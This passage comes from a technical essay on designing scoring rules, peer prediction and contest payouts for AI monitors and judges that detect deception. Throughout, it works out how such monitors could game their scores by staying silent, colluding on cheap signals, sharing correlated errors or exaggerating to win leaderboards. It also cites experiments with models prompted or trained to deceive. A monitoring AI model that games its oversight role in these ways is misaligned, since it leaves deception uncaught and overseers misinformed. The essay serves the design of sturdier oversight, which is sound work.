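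Neither scheme is robust to benefits the developer doesn't know about, such as favour with someone outside the system. Sparse audits also make payments erratic. When the mechanism audited 10% of candidates, payment variance on the search task was 15 times as high as with full audits. Zhou and colleagues supplied the payoffs and asked about relevance, so it's unclear how well these results apply to monitors that learn their incentives in training and judge deception.

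### When the decision hides the outcome

Compensation and pivot charges depend on being able to learn the truth whatever the developer decides. This is possible for a finished output, because an auditor can still read it after the developer blocks its release. It may not be possible when a judge predicts what an agent will do next, because if the developer stops the agent, nobody learns whether it would have deceived its user.

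Decision markets have the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson suggested cancelling all bets on the options not taken. As Chen and colleagues recount, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this rule lets forecasters profit by influencing the choice, like the expert who falsely disparaged wind energy. Random choices and weighted scores restore honesty, but the decision maker must then sometimes take an option that looks bad. A developer would have to let some suspicious agents continue, which might be acceptable in an isolated test environment but not when the agent is handling a customer's money.

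Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask what a decision maker can learn from an expert whose recommendation it always follows. Rewarding the expert for the accuracy of the accompanying forecast gives the expert a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of finishing its task honestly, which is good enough to let it continue, and stopping it would certainly prevent any deception. Under the Brier score, a judge who recommends stopping the agent and forecasts no deception scores 1, while one who honestly recommends letting it continue has an expected score of 0.971.

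Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment that gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of that action's outcome, its expected value to the decision maker. All such payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, which reveals the expected value. With several experts, the decision maker must not let them bet against the project, because they could then profit from bad advice.

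The yes-or-no contract is a share of this kind because it pays the judge a fixed fraction of the loss its flags prevent. The judge and the developer therefore benefit from flagging the same outputs, unless the judge has another stake that is large compared with the share.

### Flags that change their own outcome

A flag can also change whether the deception happens. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's work halfway through and forecasts the probability that the agent's final report will be deceptive. If nobody steps in, the actual probability is 60%. If the forecast is above 5%, a person questions the agent, which then usually corrects itself, and the actual probability falls to 2%. No forecast can be accurate, since any forecast above 5% lowers the probability to 2% and any other forecast leaves it at 60%.

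A flag leaves only a 2% chance of deception, so the usual scores penalize the monitor for a useful warning. Under the Brier score, reporting 60% earns 0.64 on average, while reporting just over 5% earns 0.98. The yes-or-no contract is worse, because a flag loses 0.03 points on average and silence earns 0. Under that contract, the monitor does best to stay silent, even though the agent then deceives its user 60% of the time.

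Gradual effects distort reports too. Suppose the overseer watches the agent more closely the higher the monitor's report p is, so that the probability of deception becomes 0.30 − 0.20p. A report of 25% would be accurate, because it makes the probability 25%. But the monitor's best report under the Brier score is about 28.6%, which lowers the actual probability to 24.3%. Making deception rarer, and so easier to predict, improves the monitor's score more than the inaccurate report worsens it. Here the distortion helps the user, but if closer attention made deception more likely, for example by putting the agent under pressure, the monitor would score better by under-reporting.

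Researchers call a forecast performative when it can affect the outcome it predicts, and Lovén and colleagues cite a 2023 study of such forecasts by Oesterheld and others. A flag can't change y if y describes a finished output, but it can if y depends on whether harm followed or on how an unfinished run ends. Under AgentDecept's labelling rules, for example, an agent that corrects a false claim before finishing counts as honest, so a flag that prompts the correction would look like a false alarm.

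Developers can avoid this by having the auditor judge only what the agent had written by the time the monitor reported. If they need forecasts of what the agent will do next, they can withhold a random share of the reports from everyone who might act on them, and score the monitor only on those runs. The monitor must not know which reports they will withhold, and the agent must be unable to do real harm in the meantime.

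## Scoring judges when the truth is noisy or never established

Auditors make mistakes too, and when deception is rare, even a low error rate can make most of their "deceptive" labels wrong. Suppose auditors check all 10,000 outputs in the running example. They recognise 90 of the 100 deceptive outputs and wrongly label 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest ones deceptive. About two thirds of the 288 outputs they label deceptive are therefore honest. Scored against these labels, a perfect judge appears to catch only 90 of 288 deceptive outputs, a recall of 31%.

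A proper scoring rule then rewards the judge for predicting the label instead of the truth. A judge who is certain that an output is honest does best to report a 2% chance of deception, because that is the chance that the auditors will label it deceptive. A judge who believes the chance of deception is 5% does best to report 6.4%, and one who is certain of deception does best to report 90%.

### Correcting for the auditors' errors

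Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, showed how to remove this distortion if the developer knows how often the auditors are wrong. Let z be the auditors' label, e₀ the chance that they call an honest output deceptive, and e₁ the chance that they call a deceptive output honest. The developer starts from any strictly proper score S and pays φ(p, z) instead:

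φ(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(p, 1) − e₁S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

φ(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(p, 0) − e₀S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

To check the rule, average over the two possible labels, first for a deceptive output and then for an honest one:

(1 − e₁)φ(p, 1) + e₁φ(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀]S(p, 1) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = S(p, 1)

e₀φ(p, 1) + (1 − e₀)φ(p, 0) = [(1 − e₀)(1 − e₁) − e₀e₁]S(p, 0) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) = S(p, 0)

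On average, the judge gets the same score as it would with perfect labels. If the error rates are 2% and 10%, as in the example, and the developer deducts squared errors, a judge who reports 0 loses 1.114 points when the label is "deceptive" and gains 0.023 points when it is "honest". For an honest output, these average out to zero, which is also the score with a perfect label.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. It multiplies the difference between the judge's scores under the two labels by 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁), which is 1.14 here but 5 if the auditors are wrong 40% of the time in both directions. If e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the labels have no connection with the truth and no correction is possible.

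Small mistakes about e₀ matter a lot when deception is rare. Suppose the developer assumes that the auditors wrongly accuse 5% of honest outputs, when the real figure is 2%. The judge's best report is then 0 for any belief up to 3.4%, and it stays below the 5% decision threshold until the belief reaches 8.2%. This mistake is worse under the log score, because the expected score for an output that is certainly honest rises without limit as the report approaches 0. Mistakes about e₁ do less harm. If the developer assumes 20% when the real figure is 10%, a belief of 5% only becomes a report of 5.6%. To estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, the developer would have to test the auditors on about 3,000 outputs known to be honest, such as planted cases.

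The rule also assumes that the auditors' errors are unrelated to the judge's. If the same subtle lies fool both, the correction can't detect their shared errors. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that collected forecasts about scientific claims, used surrogate scores for questions that nobody would resolve. It said the remaining challenge was to find a proxy with known error rates to use in place of the truth, and acknowledged that it couldn't say much about whether it had found the best experts.

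### Peer prediction

Sometimes there are no labels, because an audit would cost too much or the record doesn't settle the question. Peer prediction instead scores a judge against other judges' reports. The obvious version rewards two judges when they agree, but this discourages flags. Suppose two monitors each have the diligent judge's error rates and make their mistakes independently. When one finds an output suspicious, the other has only an 18% chance of flagging it, so a monitor rewarded for agreement does better by not flagging it.

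Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem for product reviews. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers like a good one 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked the product still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking it, so paying reviewers for agreement would encourage this buyer to post a false positive review. The method turns each review into a forecast of another buyer's review. "Disliked it" becomes a 54% forecast that the other buyer liked it, and "liked it" becomes a 71% forecast. The method then uses the log score to grade the forecast against the other buyer's actual review. A buyer who disliked the product expects a score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for lying.

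For the two monitors, a flag would be scored as an 18.1% forecast that the other monitor flags the output, and silence would be scored as a 5.1% forecast. Under squared-error scoring, a monitor that hides a suspicion would lose an extra 0.017 points on average. The monitor doesn't need to do this arithmetic, as long as it trusts the developer to do it correctly.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by changing its own reports while the others stay honest. But other equilibria exist, and some may score better. If both monitors stay silent on every output, their average squared error falls from 0.054 to 0.003, because silence is easy to predict. The developer must also know the probabilities that link one judge's report to another's, which are hard to estimate without labels.

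Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the second difficulty by asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The serum rewards answers that turn out "more common than collectively predicted". Suppose 100 overseers judge an output. They all predict that 15% will flag it, and 30% do. Each flag then scores ln(30/15) = 0.69, and each "honest" verdict scores ln(70/85) = −0.19. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

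Suspicious people generally treat their own suspicion as evidence that others will be suspicious too, so they predict more flags than people who noticed nothing. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate the number of flags, so an honest flag is their best answer even if they expect to be in the minority. But the theory requires a very large number of respondents for every question. A later version works for small groups, but it lets everyone get the maximum score by always giving the same answer, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*.

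### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) contrasts Prelec's approach with methods in which each judge reports on many similar, independent items. The first such method, designed by Dasgupta and Ghosh, rewards two judges for agreeing on an item, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each judge flags items. Each monitor in the example flags 5.85% of outputs, so by chance they would agree on 0.0585² + 0.9415² = 89.0% of outputs. The table shows the results if they judge the same 10,000 outputs and earn 1 point per agreement.

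| What both monitors do | Pay for plain agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Pay after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Flag 5.85% at random | 8,898 | 8,898 | 0 |
| Read and report honestly | 9,041 | 8,898 | 143 |

Flagging every output scores highest when monitors are rewarded only for agreeing, but it scores 0 after the subtraction. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, for yes-or-no judgments, full effort and honest reports form the equilibrium with the highest reward, even if some judges are better than others. Flagging everything is still an equilibrium, because a monitor that reads carefully also scores 0 if its partner flags everything. Two monitors that reverse every verdict would also score 143, so to detect the reversal the developer must at least know whether honest or deceptive outputs are more common.

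The subtraction also sets the wrong threshold. If the other monitor's error rates stay the same, a flag raises the expected score whenever the probability of deception is above the base rate of 1%, so judges with finer-grained probability estimates will flag too often, as they do under balanced accuracy. A penalty of 0.068 points per flag would move the threshold to 5%, but the developer must know the other monitor's accuracy to calculate it.

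*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to more than two answers. Its "correlated agreement" mechanism rewards any pair of reports that occurs together more often than chance. No other strategy scores higher than honesty, and judges who answer without looking at the case score strictly lower. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer only has to know which answers tend to occur together. It adds that honesty is strictly best only if no two answers tend to occur with the same set of answers. For example, if one judge's "equivocation" and "concealment" each tend to occur with both of those labels from another judge, and with no others, a judge scores the same for either label.

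To compute their surrogate scores from peer reports, Liu and Chen use another judge's report as the noisy label and estimate its error rates from how often judges agree. Suppose three monitors with the diligent judge's error rates read all 10,000 outputs. Each flags 585, any two flag about 106 in common, and all three flag about 74 in common. If the monitors make their mistakes independently and the developer knows that honest outputs are more common than deceptive ones, only one combination of base rate and error rates fits these three numbers. If everyone flags everything, the estimated error rates add up to 1, which means the reports carry no information, and everyone scores 0.

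With enough judges and outputs, each judge then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, as long as each judge uses the same strategy for every output it judges and the others' reports carry some information. On seven sets of human judgments, these scores ranked reports in much the same order as proper scores based on the true answers.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to the written answers of language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, helps to score them, and it can be far smaller than the participants. To score one participant's answer:

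1. Show the expert the question and record the probability it gives to another participant's exact answer.
2. Add the first participant's answer to the prompt and record that probability again.
3. Pay the first participant the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. Repeat this for every pair of participants and every expert, and add up the results.

An answer that makes another participant's answer four times as probable scores ln 4, or 1.39, and one that halves the probability scores −0.69. The expert never decides which answer is right. It sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to learn how they tend to respond. The idea is that someone who can solve a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but a wrong answer gives little help in predicting a right one.

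Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest reward, if all the models share prior beliefs about how everyone will answer. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pool of participants and experts is large and diverse enough, but neither result rules out collusion.

The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, drawn from well-known tests such as MATH and MMLU. The team hid the correct answers from the scoring method and used them only to check the results. In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. The team first damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The second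 round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on quality grades from either SmolLM or a 7-billion-parameter model.

In another set of experiments, the team told copies of the same model either to answer honestly or to write false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and the experts between 135 million and 7 billion. Resistance to deception grew as the participants became larger relative to the expert. Judges that only graded the answers did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

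Qiu and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone gains little from a witness. One who can't must rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps much more and false testimony does much more damage. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and false testimony.

The same pattern makes peer prediction a poor choice when a capable judge is available. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

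| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Across whole subjects, average scores and average accuracy correlated at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but at only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A larger gap also doesn't guarantee a better result on individual questions. With a 360-million-parameter expert, an honest 3-billion-parameter participant outscored its deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest participant outscored its copy on only 44%.

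Most of the deceptive participants were following a prompt, but the pattern also held for MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. The method sometimes failed when at least half the participants were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

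All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were answering exam questions, not judging whether another AI had lied. A flag with no explanation also gives the expert much less information than a page of reasoning. To use the method on monitors, a developer would probably have to score the monitors' written explanations of what the agent did.

### Cheap signals and shared mistakes

Judges can agree without learning anything about deception. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) give the example of students who grade essays by length or grammar. They proved that under any peer scoring method that works without prior knowledge of what judges will observe, all judges will in some situations earn more by reporting an easily observed feature like these than by doing the evaluation.

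The loss can be large when deception is rare. Suppose the two monitors flag every output with an even number of words. They agree on all 10,000 outputs, 5,000 more than expected by chance, so they earn 5,000 points instead of the 143 for honest work. A developer might notice that they flag half of all outputs. But if they instead flag outputs containing a harmless phrase that appears 5.85% of the time, they flag as often as honest monitors and still earn 1,102 points.

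One reply is that judges have to settle on the same signal, which is difficult for strangers who can't communicate. Gao and colleagues report that people answered truthfully in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that even a small chance of a trustworthy judge on each item removes essentially every bad equilibrium. However, their proof assumes that judges who make no effort can only guess at random, so it doesn't cover judges who share a signal that takes little effort to observe.

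Copies of one model make the same mistakes without coordinating. If two judges each make a certain mistake with probability e, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both make it with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using one kind of probe to read the models. With that correlation, the two monitors in the example would share 194 false alarms instead of 25. Only 30% of the outputs they both flagged would be deceptive, compared with 77% if their mistakes were independent. Their score after the subtraction would still rise from 143 to 488, although neither monitor would be more accurate.

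Liu and Chen's method fails in the same way. If three identical monitors flag the same 585 outputs, their flags are consistent with 5.85% of outputs being deceptive and the monitors never making mistakes.

AI judges tend to make the same errors even when their models come from different companies, so combining them helps less than combining independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families contained only about as much information as two independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated the equivalent number of independent judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36, this gives 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's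 Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

Better models may make the problem worse, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Using a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the labels.

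A developer can detect some shared mistakes without labels. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", of which exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and a developer could use this check to prove that at least 11% were. For monitors, the paired claims could be "the agent's report is accurate" and "the agent's report is misleading". But the check misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if a lie had fooled both monitors.

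### A few trusted checks

Gao and colleagues compared two schemes that check a random share of reports against a trusted evaluator. One pays for agreement with peers on the unchecked reports, and the other pays a fixed amount for them. For every peer scoring method they knew of that needs no prior knowledge, the fixed payment required no more checks than the peer scheme and usually gave a stronger guarantee. It made honesty the best strategy whatever the other judges did, while the peer scheme only made honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh had reached the opposite conclusion, dismissing random checks by the employer as "very wasteful of effort".

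With a fixed payment, the chance of a check only has to be high enough to repay the effort:

chance of a check = cost of reading / extra reward for reading when a check happens.

Suppose reading an output takes effort worth 0.001 points to a monitor, and the trusted check also awards points for agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. The diligent judge would earn an average of 0.0168 points per checked output, and a monitor that counts words would earn nothing. Checking 6% of outputs is then enough to make reading worthwhile. If the developer also rewards agreement between monitors on the same scale, counting words earns 0.5 points on every unchecked output. The developer would then have to check about 97% of outputs to make reading more rewarding than counting words. Smaller rewards for agreement between monitors lower this figure, but never below 6%.

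Gao and colleagues counted the checks but not the total cost of the payments. They also assumed that the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report. Both choices suit an AI developer who scores monitors in points and audits at random. Wright and colleagues had already used a scheme of this kind for peer grading in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

Peer scoring can still extend the effect of a few trusted checks. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. A teacher checks the top layer, and students in every other layer are rewarded for agreeing with the layer above. This makes honesty the only equilibrium if the top layer's incentives are strong enough, but every student must know their layer.

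### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions about deception may never have an answer that an auditor could check, such as how many lies a new model would have told under a different policy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and asking each forecaster to predict the median forecast of another group. (The "peer scores" on some forecasting platforms are different, because they use known outcomes.)

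The team tested this on ten questions whose answers would be known a few weeks later, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One competed for prizes under the Brier score. Another competed under reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for matching a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The third could win the same prizes only by lottery. On a standardised measure where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 under the Brier score, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of forecasts, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group, at −0.61 against −0.51.

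This is good evidence that people can aim at a trusted panel's opinion and still try to find the truth. The evidence is weaker for two groups that predict each other. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such groups could settle on an answer that takes no effort, such as zero. If everyone knows that at least one participant will work hard, and expects hard work to lead to the same answer, the best plan is to match that participant. The researchers also suggest keeping group membership secret, so that friends in opposite groups can't coordinate, and rewarding well-argued explanations.

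In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The method produced a ranking, but the study can't show that the ranking was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock later recommended reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful explanations are.

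Private evidence is a particular problem when deception is rare. Suppose an overseer notices a subtle contradiction in an output and believes there is an 80% chance that the output is deceptive. They think the other panel has one chance in 25 of noticing the contradiction, in which case its median will also be 80%. Otherwise, its median will be 1%. If the score penalises squared error against that median, the overseer's best report is about 4%, so nobody checks the output.

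Karger and colleagues' remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of noticing the contradiction, and whoever notices it tells the rest, the panel will miss it only 0.5% of the time. The overseer's best report then rises to almost 80%, but 50 more people have to read the output.

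## Contests and leaderboards between judges

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a judge scores highest on average by reporting honestly, but honest reports don't always give it the best chance of finishing first. This matters when a company deploys only the monitor at the top of a leaderboard, or gives a bonus only to its highest-scoring overseer. The judge then gains nothing from second place, so it may benefit from reports that score worse on average but win more often.

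### How competing for first place distorts reports

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses two forecasters and one event to show how a prize for the best score can reward exaggeration. Suppose judge A believes an output has an 80% chance of being deceptive and expects judge B to report 90%. Whoever has the better Brier score wins a prize. If A reports 80%, A wins only if the output is honest, which A thinks has a 20% chance. If A reports 91%, A wins if the output is deceptive, which A thinks has an 80% chance. The exaggeration worsens A's expected Brier score by only 0.0121 but quadruples A's estimated chance of winning.

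When deception is rare, the same incentive can hide it. Suppose A believes the probability of deception is 8% and expects B to report 6%. If A reports 8%, A wins 8% of the time. If A reports 4%, A wins 92% of the time, but the report is now below the 5% decision threshold.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. With more rivals, an honest judge can have no chance of winning. In an example from Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, an event has a 50% chance, Alice reports 50%, and two rivals report 90% and 10%. One of the rivals always wins. Alice can win half the time, but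 only by reporting more than 90% or less than 10%.

The gain from exaggerating shrinks as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions about numerical quantities, 30 other players and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true distributions won a prize 13.5% of the time by reporting them, 16.2% by distorting one forecast and 17.3% by distorting two. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast raised the chance of a prize by much less.

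A judge in the lead has the opposite incentive, to hedge. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, admits to doing this in a football forecasting contest at the University of York's mathematics department. With a few games to go, MacKay was ahead of the head of department and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead.

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved that having enough questions does not always make every judge honest, though many people assume it does. In their counterexample, one judge knows far more than its rivals. For example, it might know whether each output has a 10% or a 90% chance of being deceptive, while its rivals report 50% every time. If it reports honestly, it wins as long as fewer than 30% of the outputs go against its predictions. If it reports 30%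 and 70% instead, it wins as long as fewer than 40% do. This advantage exists however many outputs there are.

But the advantage of hedging can be tiny. With 32 outputs, the honest judge loses about one contest in 1,200 and the hedging judge about one in 180,000, so a judge may have little reason to hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also proved that two closely matched competitors will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough of the other's reports. They expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong competitors, because each has to beat the best of the others.

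Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at Battelle, described using this kind of strategy to beat more than 440 competitors in a 2017 basketball prediction contest. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, asked entrants to predict the US college tournament and gave prizes to the top five. Entrants submitted probabilities for all 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams, but only 63 games counted, according to *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*. Witkowski and colleagues recount that Landgraf modelled the games, then modelled what the other entrants would submit, and then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

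In an interview excerpted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that honest probabilities would have had a 15% chance of a top-five place, compared with 25% for the optimised submission. Entrants could submit two sets of predictions, and the 25% covers both, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. Another entrant, in *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, suggests using one submission for honest predictions and the other for a gamble.

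Contests also discourage judges from sharing what they notice, but Karger and colleagues wanted their forecasting teams to share such observations. A top-ten forecaster on the site Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because "it's better for me not to share".

### Prizes on Metaculus

Metaculus reduces these incentives by dividing the prize money among many forecasters. According to its *Scores FAQ*, all its scores are based on the log score. Forecasts on yes-or-no questions must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, so forecasters can't lose an infinite number of points for a single mistake.

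The baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who always says 50%. On a yes-or-no question it equals

100 × (1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened).

A forecast of 50% earns 0, and the allowed range of forecasts gives scores from −897 to +99.9.

The peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question:

100 × (own log score − average log score of the others).

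Suppose three judges put the probability that an output is deceptive at 50%, 20% and 10%, and it is deceptive. Their peer scores are +126, −11 and −115, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. Subtracting the others' average score doesn't change a judge's incentive to report honestly, because the judge's own report can't affect that average. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed payments of this form in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

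Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament forecasters by the weighted sum of their peer scores. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. If three forecasters have sums of 600, 300 and 100, they receive about 78%, 20% and 2% of the money.

Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that Metaculus squares forecasters' totals to set prizes because prizes proportional to the totals themselves would have spread the money too thinly. Metaculus recalculated past tournaments' prizes under several formulas, including some based on exponentials, which reward high scores more steeply. It also calculated how much of their prize a typical good forecaster would keep if they joined halfway through.

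| Formula | Best forecaster's share | Top ten's share | Prize kept after joining halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of baseline scores | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of peer scores | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of baseline scores | 26% | 76% | 3% |
| Exponential of peer scores | 31% | 65% | 3% |

Using the square of peer scores halved the best forecaster's average share without discouraging latecomers too much. It also doesn't reward easy questions. If everyone gives a 99.9% chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, each forecaster gains about 100 baseline points but no peer points. However, the forecasters in this comparison were competing under the old formula, so their forecasts don't show how the new one would change their behaviour.

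Metaculus calls the new method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. In general, as MacKay notes, a curved function of a proper score is not proper. Squaring makes each extra point worth more to someone who already has many, so a forecaster gains from variance. The size of the distortion is easy to work out if one treats the other forecasters' part of the prize calculation as fixed. Let M be the total that a forecaster expects from all other questions, and let X₁ and X₀ be their peer scores on this question if the answer is yes or no. The best report p for a forecaster with belief q then satisfies

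p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (M + X₁)/(M + X₀).

The last factor approaches 1 as M grows. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 30% when everyone else reports 10%. If they expect 600 points from 30 other questions, their best report is about 35%. If they expect 6,000 points from 300 questions, it is 30.5%. So the claim is approximately true for a successful forecaster in a long tournament.

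It fails badly if the questions depend on the same fact. Suppose the forecaster expects 400 points from 20 unrelated questions, and ten more questions all depend on one fact that the forecaster thinks is 30% likely. Under the same assumption, the forecaster's best report on those ten is 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus allows. Metaculus typically lowers the weight of highly correlated questions to limit this. The same precaution would matter in a contest between monitors, since many outputs from one model may reflect the same habit.

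Forecasters near the bottom also have a reason to gamble, because someone with a negative total late in a tournament has no prize to lose. For tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, Metaculus pays no prizes below $50, so forecasters just under that limit also have a reason to take risks.

### Questions that close early

Some questions can close early only if the answer goes one way. For example, if overseers forecast whether auditors will catch a model deceiving a customer within the next year, the question can close as a yes at the first confirmed case, but it can't close as a no until the year ends.

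Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time a question was scheduled to stay open. If the question closes early, the remaining days count as zeros, which Metaculus calls truncation. Correct forecasters are often surprised by their small scores, but without the zeros, the first few days would count far more if the question resolved yes than if it resolved no. Forecasters could exploit this by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus had already changed how it treated early closings in its *New scoring system* (2016).

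Sempere and Lawsen proved that Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, used a rule with this flaw. It multiplied a forecaster's average Brier loss by the share of the question's life during which they had a forecast, but that life ended when the question closed. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a yes after two weeks, and otherwise the answer will be no after a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and then, if the question is still open, safely reports 0. Their expected loss is

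0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

If the answer is yes, the question is open only for the first two weeks, so they make up the whole score. If the answer is no, they are only 2 of the 52 weeks scored. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% therefore minimizes expected loss by reporting 74%. If the days after an early close are also counted, the first two weeks have a weight of 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is 10%.

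The distortion can be even larger. If a two-year question has a 1% chance of resolving yes on the first day and will otherwise resolve no, the best first report is about 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they entered the 1% into their formula as 1. They also found a question about Thailand's prime minister on which the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. One question is weak evidence, though, and they don't think people inflated their forecasts deliberately.

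Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the US government forecasting tournament that used the rule, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's private platform for its best forecasters uses a proper rule.

It is unclear whether the public site has fixed the flaw. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, whose scoring section dates from June 2024, the site still multiplies by a participation rate, defined as the percentage of "possible days" with an active forecast. If possible days include those after an early close, the rule is now proper in this respect; otherwise, the flaw remains. The FAQ doesn't mention any correction.

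The FAQ describes a similar problem with the site's themed contests, which it calls challenges. If a question is still open when a challenge ends, it usually moves to a later challenge, but if the event has already happened, the question counts in the current one. Anyone who cares only about the current leaderboard therefore does best to report close to 100% on such questions, because only a yes will count. A forecaster on another platform publicly reasoned the same way, expecting many points from a yes and writing that a no would probably come only in five years, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

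### Event lotteries

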